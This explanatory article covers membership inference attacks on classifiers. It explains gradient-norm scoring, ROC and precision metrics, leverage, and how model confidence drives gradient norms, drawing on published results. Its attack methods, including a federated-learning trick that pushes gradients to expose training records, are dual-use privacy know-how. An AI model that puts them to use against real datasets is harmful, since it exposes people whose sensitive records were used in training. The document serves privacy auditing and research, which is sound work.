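# Gradient norms as a signal of training-set membership, and how model confidence misleads their evaluation

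## What does a membership test measure, and how is it scored?

Membership inference uses a trained machine-learning model to decide whether a particular example was in the model's training data. Examples in the training data are called members, and all others are non-members. A membership test gives each example a membership score, and a higher score is stronger evidence that the example is a member. The score can be based on the model's error on the example, the probability the model gives to the right answer, or the example's gradient, which is roughly the change that one more training step on that example would make to the model's parameters. A small gradient counts as evidence of membership because training tends to shrink the gradients of the examples it uses.

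A membership score measures how a trained model behaves on an example, and the test infers from this whether the example was in the training set. The inference is reliable only to the extent that training on an example changes the model's behaviour in a way that other causes seldom do. Researchers call this change memorisation.

### The membership game

To measure how often a test is right, a researcher needs examples whose membership is known. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) sets this up as a game. A challenger draws a training set, trains a model on it and flips a coin to decide whether to pick a random example from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The tester receives the example with its correct label, may query the model, and must say whether the example came from the training set.

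In practice, researchers play thousands of rounds at once by splitting a dataset in half at random. Carlini and colleagues trained an image classifier on 25,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, and held back another 25,000 as non-members. Dodd, Shilov and colleagues (2025) split their image datasets the same way in *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*. The two halves together form the candidate pool, the set of examples to be tested. Because the split is random, the only systematic difference between the halves is that the model was trained on one of them.

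A membership test is a statistical hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the example was not in the training data, and the tester rejects it when the score is high enough. A false positive is a non-member that the tester calls a member, and a false negative, or miss, is a member that the tester fails to identify.

### Who runs these tests, and which error hurts

Most people who run membership tests are auditing privacy. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on the records of patients with HIV or cancer, where anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns the diagnosis. A developer can run the test before releasing a model to estimate what an outsider could infer. Dodd and colleagues connect this practice with European data-protection law and with guidance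 from the UK's Information Commissioner.

The other main use of a membership test is to establish whether someone's data was used to train a model. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, point to lawsuits by Getty Images, the New York Times and others, which allege that developers trained on material without permission. A plaintiff in such a case would want to present a test result to the judge as evidence.

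In both uses, a "member" verdict is a claim about one person's record or one document. A miss changes little, but a false accusation is wrong about somebody and also discredits the test's correct verdicts. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, describe how this could happen in court. An auditor shows a judge or jury that the test flags a sensitive record. The accused company responds by running the same test on close neighbours of that record, which it never trained on, and the test flags many of those too. The auditor may well have been right about the company, but the evidence is no longer very convincing. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) likewise treats a test as possibly unsuitable for auditing if most of its positive findings lack support, however well it discriminates on average.

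Missing a training-set member is sometimes a worse error than a false positive. In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) consider a copyright owner who wants a list of every work that might be in a model, and a developer who wants to purge unauthorised material from a training corpus. Both can tolerate more false positives because someone will check the flagged items afterwards. The usual preference for few false positives applies when the test result is itself the evidence.

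### One small classifier

Take a classifier that sorts pictures into cat, dog and horse. It receives each picture as two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and combines them using six weights, which are its parameters:

$$z_{\text{cat}} = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_{\text{dog}} = 0\,x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_{\text{horse}} = x_1 - 2x_2 .$$

The three results are the logits, the model's raw outputs for the classes. A picture of a cat with measurements (2, 1) has logits 3, 1 and 0. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

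$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

Here that gives 0.844 for cat, 0.114 for dog and 0.042 for horse. The confidence is the probability of the true class, cat, which is 0.844. The cross-entropy loss, the error that training tries to reduce, is the negative natural logarithm of the confidence, about 0.17. The margin is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, 3 − 1 = 2. The margin is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong.

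The per-example gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss on this picture changes as that weight increases. For a model this simple, the slope for the weight that links measurement $j$ to class $k$ is $(p_k - y_k)\,x_j$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The cat's six slopes are −0.312 and −0.156 for the cat weights, 0.228 and 0.114 for dog, and 0.084 and 0.042 for horse. The gradient norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 0.44. The membership score is the negative of the norm, −0.44, so that smaller gradients score higher.

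A picture of a dog has measurements (1, 2). Its logits are 3, 2 and −3, so the classifier wrongly favours cat. The confidence is 0.268, the loss 1.32, the margin −1 and the gradient norm 2.31. A gradient-norm test therefore ranks the cat well above the dog as a likely member. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, interpret a large norm the same way, as a sign that the parameters would need major re-tuning to fit the example. In a real network the list of slopes has millions of entries, but the calculation is the same.

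To compute these slopes, the tester needs access to the model's internals, which is called white-box access. With black-box access, the tester sees only the outputs. The output probabilities are enough to compute the confidence, the loss and the margin, since the natural logarithm of 0.844/0.114 is again 2. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) consider black-box tests the more relevant threat because outsiders can more feasibly observe outputs alone. They describe the gains from white-box access as marginal, if any. A developer auditing its own model has both kinds of access.

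### From ten scores to a curve

Suppose the tester scores ten pictures, five members and five non-members, and sorts them from the smallest gradient norm to the largest. The tester then chooses a cutoff row and calls every picture down to that row a member. For each possible cutoff, the table gives the true-positive rate (TPR), the share of members the tester finds, and the false-positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members the tester wrongly calls members.

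| Place | Gradient norm | Truth | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | non-member | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.05 | member | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.11 | member | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.20 | member | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.31 | non-member | 60% | 40% |
| 6 | 0.44 (the cat) | member | 80% | 40% |
| 7 | 0.90 | member | 100% | 40% |
| 8 | 1.40 | non-member | 100% | 60% |
| 9 | 2.31 (the dog) | non-member | 100% | 80% |
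| 10 | 2.95 | non-member | 100% | 100% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis. It starts at zero, moves one step up for each member and one step right for each non-member. Using scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts lets a researcher examine the test at every possible FPR, which is the reason *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (Rossi, Aerni and colleagues, 2025) gives for using them.

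AUC is the area under the curve, and it equals the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. In the example, the curve has height 0 over the first fifth of the FPR axis, 0.6 over the second and 1 over the remaining three, so the area is 0.12 + 0.60 = 0.72. Counting pairs gives the same result, because the five members and five non-members form 25 pairs, and the member has the smaller gradient, and so the higher score, in 18 of them (18/25 = 0.72).

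Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of members correctly identified and the share of non-members correctly identified, ½(TPR + 1 − FPR). It depends on the cutoff, and *DIME* (2026), which tests image-generating models, reports the best value over all cutoffs. In the table, the best value is in row 7, where ½(1 + 0.6) = 0.8.

To compute TPR at a fixed FPR, the researcher sets a maximum FPR and takes the highest TPR achievable within it. With a maximum of 20%, the ten pictures give a TPR of 60%. With a maximum of 10%, the tester can't label any non-member as a member, and the TPR is zero because a non-member has the smallest gradient of all. AUC and balanced accuracy are average-case metrics, so either can be respectable even when the test identifies no members at a low FPR.

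Strict FPR ceilings also require many non-members. With only five, the FPR can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. Researchers usually want the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% or less, and in the pool used by Carlini and colleagues, 0.1% allows 25 false positives among 25,000 non-members. Their stricter suggestion of 0.001% allows none in a pool of that size, because a single false positive would already give an FPR of 0.004%.

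The baseline is random guessing. A tester who ignores the model and calls each picture a member with probability 30% will flag about 30% of the members and about 30% of the non-members. Whatever the probability, TPR equals FPR on average, so guessing follows the diagonal of the plot, with an AUC of 0.5 and a balanced accuracy of 0.5. At an FPR of 0.1%, guessing achieves a TPR of only 0.1%, so a test with a TPR of 5% identifies fifty times as many members.

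That ratio has a formal use in audits of differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one record can influence what a training procedure produces. As *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) sets out, a guarantee with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ implies, for every membership test and at every FPR,

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta .$$

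An auditor can rearrange the inequality to get a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ from a measured TPR and FPR. With $\delta$ close to zero, a TPR of 50% at an FPR of 5% implies that $\varepsilon$ is at least ln 10, about 2.3. A TPR of 2% at an FPR of 0.01% implies that it is at least ln 200, about 5.3. The second result is much stronger evidence of a leak, even though the test finds far fewer members. A real audit would also allow for sampling error in both rates.

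The FPR is the share of non-members in a pool that a test wrongly calls members, for one fixed model. Zhang and colleagues object that a court instead needs the chance of falsely accusing the developer over the particular document in dispute, across all the models that training without it might have produced. The two can differ. Suppose that models trained without the document have, by luck of training, a loss of 0 on it half the time and 1 otherwise, and always have a loss of 1 on every other non-member. A test that calls any document with a loss below 0.5 a member will flag none of the other non-members, so the FPR measured on them is zero, but the chance of a false accusation over the disputed document is one half. A researcher can measure that chance in a laboratory by retraining the model many times, but no outsider can do this for a large commercial model. Zhang and colleagues therefore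 conclude that membership tests cannot prove that such a model was trained on ordinary data.

### Base rates

TPR and FPR do not depend on how many of the candidates are members, since each rate concerns one group alone. The tester's practical question does depend on it: given that the test has flagged this example, how likely is it to be a member? That probability is the precision, also called positive predictive value. If a fraction $p$ of the candidates are members,

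$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \text{FPR}} .$$

A test's precision, the fraction of flagged candidates that are members, can change greatly with the proportion of members even when its ROC curve stays the same. For example, if half of 1,000 candidates are members, a test with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 5% flags 250 of the 500 members and 25 of the 500 non-members, so its precision is 250/275, or 91%. If only 1% of 10,000 candidates are members, the same test flags 50 of the 100 members and 495 of the 9,900 non-members, so its precision is 50/545, or 9%.

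Rezaei and Liu showed the effect on a real test, aimed at a classifier for CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10. The test's precision was 87% with five members to every non-member in the pool, 58% with equal numbers, and 21% with five non-members to every member. Its TPR stayed near 88% and its FPR near 64% in all three cases. The 87% is only four points higher than the precision of a rule that calls everything a member, which is 83% on the same pool.

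Even a very good test can produce a large share of false accusations when members are rare. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) changed the membership game so that the probability $p$ of drawing a member need not be one half. In one of their examples, the test has an FPR of 1% and a TPR of about 99%, but there are a hundred non-members for every member, so about half of its accusations are false. They think such ratios are more realistic than an even split, since a training set might hold the patients one hospital admitted during an epidemic while the candidates are the whole city. The right value of $p$ is often unknown, though, and Rezaei and Liu saw no practical way to estimate it for natural images.

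Jebreel and colleagues ask for a precision of at least 95% when one candidate in ten is a member. By the formula above, a test with a TPR of 50% would need an FPR below 0.3% to meet that standard.

The tester must also hit the intended FPR, which is harder outside the laboratory. Chen and colleagues separate an audit mode, where the tester knows who the members are and can set the cutoff exactly, from an attack mode, where the tester must set it using other data. Jebreel and Sánchez measured the difference for the Likelihood-Ratio Attack (LiRA), a strong test that relies on reference models, which the tester trains on similar data with and without the example. On CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with standard precautions against overfitting, they set cutoffs from the reference models and aimed for an FPR of 0.001%. The actual FPR averaged 0.033% and varied widely between models. Precision averaged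 91% when one candidate in ten was a member, and 67% when one in a hundred was.

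## Why do training examples tend to have smaller gradients?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method for training neural networks, takes a few training examples at a time, computes the gradient of the loss on them, and moves the parameters a short distance in the opposite direction. Each step lowers the loss on those examples. It lowers the loss on an example outside the training set only if that example has a similar gradient.

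If $g_i$ and $g_j$ are the gradients of two examples, a small step on example $i$ with step size $\eta$ changes the loss on example $j$ by approximately

$$\Delta \ell_j \approx -\eta \, g_i \cdot g_j .$$

When $j$ is the training example itself, the change is $-\eta\lVert g_i\rVert^2$, which is never positive. For any other example, the change can be positive or negative.

When we train the cat, dog and horse classifier for one step, with $\eta = 0.1$, on the dog it got wrong, that dog's gradient norm falls from 2.31 to 1.79. The improvement generalises to another dog, with measurements (0, 2), that isn't used in training. Its norm falls from 1.41 to 1.01 because its gradient points in a similar direction. The cat's norm rises from 0.44 to 0.68, since the step has made "dog" a more likely answer for pictures like it. If the cat is also in the training set, a later step on it will bring its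 norm back down, but otherwise its norm depends on how steps on other pictures happen to affect it.

A member gets its own correction in every epoch (one pass through the training data), and a full training run may have hundreds of epochs. Later corrections lower its loss by less. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) calls the remaining possible improvement on an example the "optimisation gap" and treats it as a basic signal of membership. The paper describes measuring the gap directly by fine-tuning the model a little further on a mix of members and non-members and recording how far each example's loss falls. By the formula above, the squared gradient norm estimates this fall in loss for a single small step, and the tester can compute it without changing the model.

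SGD lowers the average loss, though, and this does not force each member's gradient to zero. Where the average loss is lowest, the members' gradients add up to zero, but one example may still pull a parameter up while another pulls it down. Every gradient is zero only if the model fits every example perfectly. *LeakBoost* (2026) rightly claims only that overfitting or memorisation can make the gradients of training examples systematically different from those of unseen data.

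### An exact answer for least squares

Least-squares regression has a simple formula for how much training on an example shrinks its gradient, but deep networks do not.

Suppose there are $n$ examples, each with a list of $d$ measurements $x_i$ and a target $y_i$. Least squares chooses $d$ parameters to minimise the sum of squared errors. The residual $e_i$ is the target minus the model's prediction. If the loss on one example is half its squared residual, the gradient is $-e_i x_i$ and the gradient norm is $|e_i|\,\lVert x_i\rVert$. Training cannot change $x_i$, so the norm rises and falls with the size of the residual.

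Now let $e_{-i}$ be the residual that the same example would have if the model had trained only on the other $n-1$. The two residuals are related by

$$e_i = (1-h_i)\,e_{-i}, \qquad h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i ,$$

where $X$ is the matrix with one row of measurements per example and $h_i$ is the example's leverage. Ding (2024), in *Linear Model and Extensions*, a textbook, proves this by deleting a row of $X$ and working out the new inverse.

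Ding also derives that raising an example's target by one unit raises the model's prediction for that example by $h_i$, which gives a shorter proof. Suppose we train the model without example $i$, then put the example back with the model's prediction for it as the target. The model already fits this point perfectly, so it is still the least-squares solution. If we then move the target to its true value, a distance of $e_{-i}$, the prediction moves by $h_i e_{-i}$, leaving a residual of $(1-h_i)e_{-i}$. Statisticians use this formula in cross-validation to get all $n$ leave-one-out errors from a single fit, a shortcut given in Stanford's *Leave one out cross-validation (LOOCV)*.

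So training on an example multiplies its gradient norm by $1-h_i$ and its loss by $(1-h_i)^2$. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and its average over the training set is $d/n$, the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. With 10 parameters and 1,000 examples, the average is 1%, so training on a typical member shortens its gradient by only about 1%. If there are as many parameters as examples, and no example's measurements are a linear combination of the others', every leverage is 1 and the model fits all its members exactly. Within a dataset, leverage is highest for examples whose measurements are far from the centre of the data.

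The table shows a straight line fitted to five points. The line has two parameters, an intercept and a slope. The first four points lie on the line $y = x$, and the fifth is far to the right and well below it.

| $x$ | $y$ | Leverage | Residual if left out | Residual as a member | Gradient norm if left out | Gradient norm as a member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.38 | −1.29 | −0.80 | 1.29 | 0.80 |
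| 1 | 1 | 0.28 | −0.28 | −0.20 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 1.15 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 3.95 | 3.16 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.92 | −5.00 | −0.40 | 45.28 | 3.62 |

Membership shrinks all five gradients, by between 20% and 92%. But a tester who has only the trained model sees only the last column. The fifth point has the largest norm there and so looks least like a member, even though training on it made by far the most difference. The point at $x = 1$ would have a norm of 0.39 even if training had left it out. That is smaller than the norm of any of the other four as members, so the tester would probably call it a member either way.

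Training shrinks an example's gradient norm relative to the norm it would have had as a non-member. In this small dataset, that baseline ranges from 0.39 to 45.28, so no single cutoff can account for the differences between examples.

Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, apply the leave-one-out formula to membership inference. They fix one example, draw the rest of the training data at random from a Gaussian model, and calculate how much lower the example's loss is on average when the training set includes it. For large $n$, the difference is approximately

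$$\frac{2\,\varepsilon_i^2\,\bar h_i}{n-d} .$$

Here $\bar h_i$ measures how unusual the example's measurements are in the whole population, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the error that even the true model would make on it. The two multiply, so the most exposed examples are both unusual and hard to predict. The difference also shrinks as the dataset grows. In this setting, the best test on a given example is a cutoff on its loss, but the right cutoff depends on the losses that example would have as a non-member.

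The last layer of most classifiers is linear, so Dorseuil and colleagues also compute leverage there and combine it with the example's error to estimate how exposed each member is. To check the estimates, they trained 200 reference models, used LiRA to find the 1% of members most exposed to it, and counted how many of these were in the top 5% by each score that takes less computation than LiRA. A random ranking would include 5% of them. On a CIFAR-10 network, the top 5% by gradient norm included 37% of them, compared with 54% for the loss and 63% for the leverage-based score. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 12%, 24% and 37%. The gradient norm did better than the loss on a set of blood-cell images, 82% to 74%, but it was no better than chance on a fully fine-tuned language classifier.

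These rankings put the largest gradients first, whereas a membership score puts them last. The two orderings are consistent because the rankings contain only known members. A member whose gradient is still large after training was often a hard example from the start, like the fifth point in the table.

### Deep networks

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018) argued in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* that gradients can signal membership in deep networks because SGD pushes the gradient of every training record towards zero, and a gradient with millions of entries is too large to behave the same way on unseen data. They then tracked the last-layer gradient norm while training a network on Purchase100, a dataset of shopping histories sorted into a hundred classes. The norms fell over the epochs only for members.

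A second experiment is better evidence about the cause, because the attacker intervenes in the training. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model by exchanging parameter updates instead of data. A dishonest party, or the server that combines the updates, can push the parameters in the direction that raises the loss on a chosen record. If another party is training on that record, its next round of SGD pushes the gradient back down; otherwise the gradient keeps growing. Nasr and colleagues saw this on Purchase100, where the targeted members' norms stayed close to those of other members while the targeted non-members' norms kept rising.

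The signal also builds up late in training. A server observing AlexNet as it trained on CIFAR-100 inferred membership with 57.4% accuracy from snapshots of epochs 5 to 25, and 85.1% from snapshots of epochs 100 to 300. Random guessing would give 50%.

Gradients from later layers leak slightly more information about membership than those from earlier layers. On a fully trained AlexNet, the attack was right 75.1% of the time using gradients from the last layer, 74.6% using the second from last, 73.5% using the third from last, and 72.6% using the fourth from last. Combining all four gave 75.15%. Nasr and colleagues explain that early layers extract simple features that generalise well, while the last layers perform the harder task of connecting abstract features to classes and depend more on the particular training set.

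They also compared gradients with the outputs of the network's layers. The last column of the table below is a baseline, the gap attack, which labels an example a member whenever the model classifies it correctly. Its values are calculated from the two accuracies.

| Model and data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack on outputs | Attack on gradients | Gap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
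| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 99% | 44% | 74.6% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 89% | 73% | 62.2% | 64.3% | 58.0% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 100% | 82% | 67.7% | 74.3% | 59.0% |
| Fully connected, Texas100 | 81.6% | 52% | 63.3% | 68.3% | 64.8% |
| Fully connected, Purchase100 | 100% | 80% | 67.6% | 73.4% | 60.0% |

Gradients did better than outputs on all five models, by 0.5 to 6.6 percentage points. On AlexNet, however, the gap attack should beat both without using gradients, because the model is so overfitted that a correct answer is already good evidence of membership. The layer-by-layer comparison above also comes from AlexNet.

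DenseNet is the more interesting case because it generalises fairly well, yet its gradients still gave the attack a clear advantage. The size of that advantage is unclear because the paper gives two different figures for the black-box attack on DenseNet. The introduction gives 54.5%, which would make the gain from gradients almost 20 points. The results table gives 67.7%, the same as for the attack on all the layers' outputs, which would make the gain 6.6 points.

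Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference between DenseNet and ResNet to size, as their DenseNet has 25.6 million parameters and their ResNet 1.7 million. How well each network fits its training data probably matters too. DenseNet classifies all of its training images correctly, but ResNet misclassifies 11% of them, and those members will have large gradients. Both explanations are consistent with the measured norms, since members and non-members are easier to tell apart by gradient norm in DenseNet than in ResNet.

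These figures all measure the accuracy of a neural network trained to detect membership, not of the gradient norm alone. The network receives the whole gradient of each layer it uses, and in its full version also the layers' outputs, the loss and the true label, and it outputs a probability of membership. The norm keeps only the gradient's length. For the CIFAR-100 models, the network learned from 25,000 known members and 5,000 known non-members, which few real attackers would have.

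A version of the attack that needs no known members comes closer to using the norm. It compresses the same information into one number per example, sorts the examples into two clusters, and labels the cluster with the smaller average gradient norm as the members. It was right 75.0% of the time on AlexNet, 71.2% on DenseNet and 63.1% on ResNet. The attack uses the norm to label the clusters, but it still uses the other features to sort the examples.

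### Computing the score

Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *ImpMIA*, could not run the original attack because its code was unavailable. They included a plain gradient-norm score in their comparison, and their recipe is a good example of current practice for image classifiers:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for one candidate image and its label, separately from all other images.
2. Split the gradient by layer and take the norm of each part.
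3. Within each layer, rank all the candidates, giving the highest rank to the smallest norm.
4. Do the same for the image's mirror image, and average the ranks over all layers and both versions.

The score includes the mirror image because training often flips images at random, so the network may have learned from either version. Ranking keeps layers with large gradients from dominating the score. Suppose three images have norms of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 in one layer and 5, 3 and 8 in another. The norm of the whole gradient is almost exactly 5, 3 and 8, so the first layer has almost no influence. With ranks, where 3 marks the smallest norm, the images get 3, 2 and 1 in the first layer and 2, 3 and 1 in the second. The first two images now tie with an average rank of 2.5. But ranking also makes an image's score depend on the other candidates, so the same image, tested on the same model, can get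 a different score when the tester changes the candidate pool.

The usual norm for parameter gradients is the Euclidean one, as computed for the cat picture. The choice of layers is less settled. Golbari and colleagues give every layer equal weight in the recipe above. Their own attack, which uses gradients differently, takes all the convolutional layers for CIFAR-10 but only the final ones for CIFAR-100. They reason that with a hundred classes, the early layers have to work for all of them, and most of the memorisation happens near the output. Using a single layer also takes much less computation. Dorseuil and colleagues restricted their exposure score to the last layer and found that it was faster and had higher recall than a whole-network version.

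Golbari and colleagues test a second version of the score, which replaces the loss with the margin. Unlike the loss gradient, the margin gradient does not automatically shrink as the model becomes more confident in the true class.

### Parameter gradients and input gradients

Some papers on membership inference use input gradients, which measure how the model's output or loss changes as each pixel or measurement of the input changes, with the parameters held fixed. For the cat picture, the loss has six parameter slopes, one for each weight, and two input slopes, −0.114 for $x_1$ and −0.126 for $x_2$.

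SGD adjusts parameters, not inputs, so the argument at the start of this section does not directly apply to input gradients. Input gradients often shrink anyway. In the small classifier, both kinds of gradient contain the same three errors, $p_k - y_k$. The parameter gradient multiplies them by the picture's measurements, and the input gradient multiplies them by the weights, so both gradients are small when the errors are small.

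Computing a parameter gradient requires white-box access, but a company may give its users input gradients as explanations, because they indicate which features of an application or a scan affected the decision. In *SoK*, a review of 25 attacks that exploit explanations, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) argue that "black-box" and "white-box" are poor labels for this situation. A service can keep its parameters secret and still return the full input gradient with every answer. If the model is linear, one such gradient reveals all its weights. Withholding explanations does not remove the risk, since some attackers can build their own from the model's predictions.

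Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *Exploiting Transparency Measures for Membership Inference*, tested whether input gradients reveal membership. Their attacker was a neural network that received the input gradient of the model's output, which can be computed without the true label. On three of their datasets, they then replaced this network with a simple decision tree that used only the sum of the gradient's absolute values (its 1-norm). The tree did slightly worse than the network on Purchase100, about the same on Texas hospital records, and slightly better on CIFAR-100, so almost all the useful information was in the gradient's norm.

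Shokri and colleagues suspect that the gradient's length mostly reflects the model's certainty. Models tend to make more certain predictions on their training data, and when a prediction is very certain, small changes to the input hardly move it. Consistent with this, giving the attacker both the gradient and the full list of output probabilities did not work much better than giving it only one of them. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) mentions a related attack from 2023, which groups examples by how sensitive the model's predictions are and can work with a single record.

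Input gradients have the same baseline problem. In *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data*, Huang, Pawelczyk and Lakkaraju (2024) used saliency maps, a common form of input-gradient explanation, to attack image models fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They applied one cutoff to the variance of every example's explanation, a measure of how unevenly its values are spread. This gave an AUC of 0.56 and a TPR of 0.12% at an FPR of 0.1%, barely better than guessing. They then compared each example's variance with its variance under reference models trained with and without that example. The AUC rose only to 0.61, but the TPR at the same FPR rose to 1.5%. The same comparison using the 1-norm instead of the variance raised the TPR to 9.3%.

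## How much of the gradient norm is the model's confidence?

Most classifiers end in a linear layer. The earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers $f$, called its features, and the last layer multiplies the features by a matrix of weights $W$ to get the logits. The cat, dog and horse classifier has only this layer, so its features are the picture's two measurements.

As before, the slope for the weight that links feature $j$ to class $k$ is $(p_k - y_k)f_j$. If we square all these slopes and add them up, the total is the product of a sum over classes and a sum over features. Taking the square root gives

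$$\lVert \nabla_W \ell \rVert = \lVert p - e_y \rVert \; \lVert f \rVert .$$

The vector $e_y$ has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other, so the error vector $p - e_y$ lists how far each probability is from its ideal value. The other factor, $\lVert f \rVert$, is the feature norm. Kirsch (2023) derives the same result for a linear classifier in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*.

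For the cat picture, the error vector is (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042), which has length 0.198. Multiplying this length by the feature norm, √5 (about 2.24), gives a gradient norm of 0.44. The dog picture has the same feature norm, but its error vector has length 1.03, so its gradient norm is 2.31. The difference between the two gradient norms comes entirely from the model's probabilities.

### From confidence to gradient norm

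Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of $1-\varepsilon$. The error vector then has $-\varepsilon$ in the true class's place, and the other $C-1$ classes share the remaining probability $\varepsilon$. The vector is shortest when they share it equally and longest when one wrong class gets all of it:

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{C}{C-1}} \;\le\; \lVert p-e_y\rVert \;\le\; \varepsilon\sqrt{2} .$$

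With two classes the bounds are equal, so the confidence determines the length exactly. With ten classes the bounds are 1.05ε and 1.41ε, so the lengths for two examples with the same confidence can differ by at most 34%.

The table applies the bounds to a ten-class model and an example with a feature norm of 10.

| Confidence | Loss | Smallest gradient norm | Largest gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
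| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.05 | 1.41 |
| 0.40 | 0.92 | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 10.4 | 14.0 |

The gradient norm at a confidence of 0.40 is at least 447 times the norm at 0.999. Feature norms vary too, but probably by much less. Image classifiers usually include normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a moderate range, so one image's feature norm might be two or three times another's. Tripling the feature norm increases the gradient norm as much as lowering the confidence from 0.999 to 0.997.

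The gradient norm therefore ranks examples much as the loss does. When ε is small, the loss is almost equal to ε, so the last-layer gradient norm is between 1.05 and 1.41 times the product of the loss and the feature norm. At very low confidence, the loss can grow without limit, but the error vector's length cannot exceed √2. This cap compresses the differences in gradient norm between the hardest examples but has little effect on their order.

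When the model misclassifies an example, some other class has at least as much probability as the true one, so the error vector's length is at least √½, or about 0.71. The length can never exceed 1.41, so it varies by at most a factor of two among misclassified examples, whereas it can be arbitrarily close to zero for correctly classified ones. A gradient-norm test therefore ranks misclassified examples near the bottom, as the gap attack does, and orders the correctly classified ones mostly by confidence.

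### The whole network

The gradient with respect to all the parameters of a deep network contains the same error vector. Let $J$ be the matrix with one row per logit, where each row is the gradient of that logit with respect to every parameter. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = J^\top (p - e_y) .$$

The length of this gradient is at most $s\,\lVert p-e_y\rVert$, where $s$ is the largest factor by which $J^\top$ can stretch a vector. As confidence approaches 1, the error vector shrinks to zero and the gradient shrinks with it, unless the logit gradients grow just as fast. The formula has no membership term, so a non-member that the model classifies with a confidence of 0.9999 has a small gradient for the same reason a member does.

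Training on an example can change its gradient norm in two ways, by raising the model's confidence or by changing the logit gradients in $J$. A change in confidence also changes the loss, which takes less compute to measure, so the gradient norm can improve on the loss only if the logit gradients differ between members and non-members. The margin gradient leaves out the error vector, and its norm in the last layer is √2 times the feature norm, whatever the model's confidence.

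*Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) describes a case in which the logit gradients make little difference to the gradient norm. If these gradients are roughly at right angles to each other and about equally long for every class and example, the norm is close to a constant times the length of the error vector. The paper's experiments suggest that this approximation becomes accurate after a few epochs of training.

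### Separating right answers from wrong ones

A membership test that only detects correct answers would do no better than guessing if the model classified every candidate correctly. In 2020, Rezaei and Liu therefore evaluated membership tests separately on examples a model classified correctly and examples it got wrong.

They attacked nine trained image classifiers under conditions generous to the attacker, who was told the membership of up to 80% of the examples and tested on the rest. They reduced each gradient to seven statistics: the sum of its absolute values, its Euclidean norm, its smallest and largest absolute values, its mean, and its skewness and kurtosis, which describe how its entries are distributed. A logistic regression predicted membership from these statistics. For comparison, they trained neural networks, random forests and boosted trees on the model's output probabilities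 and reported the best result.

The table gives the results for correctly classified examples. The accuracy is balanced accuracy, so guessing would give 50%.

| Model and data | Accuracy from confidence | FPR from confidence | Accuracy from gradients | FPR from gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 50.0% | 50% | 52.1% | 43% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 50.5% | 92% | 51.9% | 41% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 51.8% | 92% | 52.8% | 22% |
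| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 54.0% | 81% | 54.9% | 16% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 55.1% | 83% | 57.7% | 31% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 54.0% | 84% | 53.0% | 38% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 60.6% | 77% | 69.7% | 8% |
| InceptionV3, ImageNet | 50.0% | 45% | 49.3% | 43% |
| Xception, ImageNet | 50.7% | 50% | 53.5% | 37% |

On seven of the nine models, the gradient attack was within five percentage points of guessing. It always had a lower FPR than the confidence attack, but it also found fewer members. Neither attack would be much use to an auditor on the CIFAR-10 ResNet. The two columns imply that the gradient attack flagged 27% of members and 22% of non-members, while the confidence attack flagged 95% and 92%.

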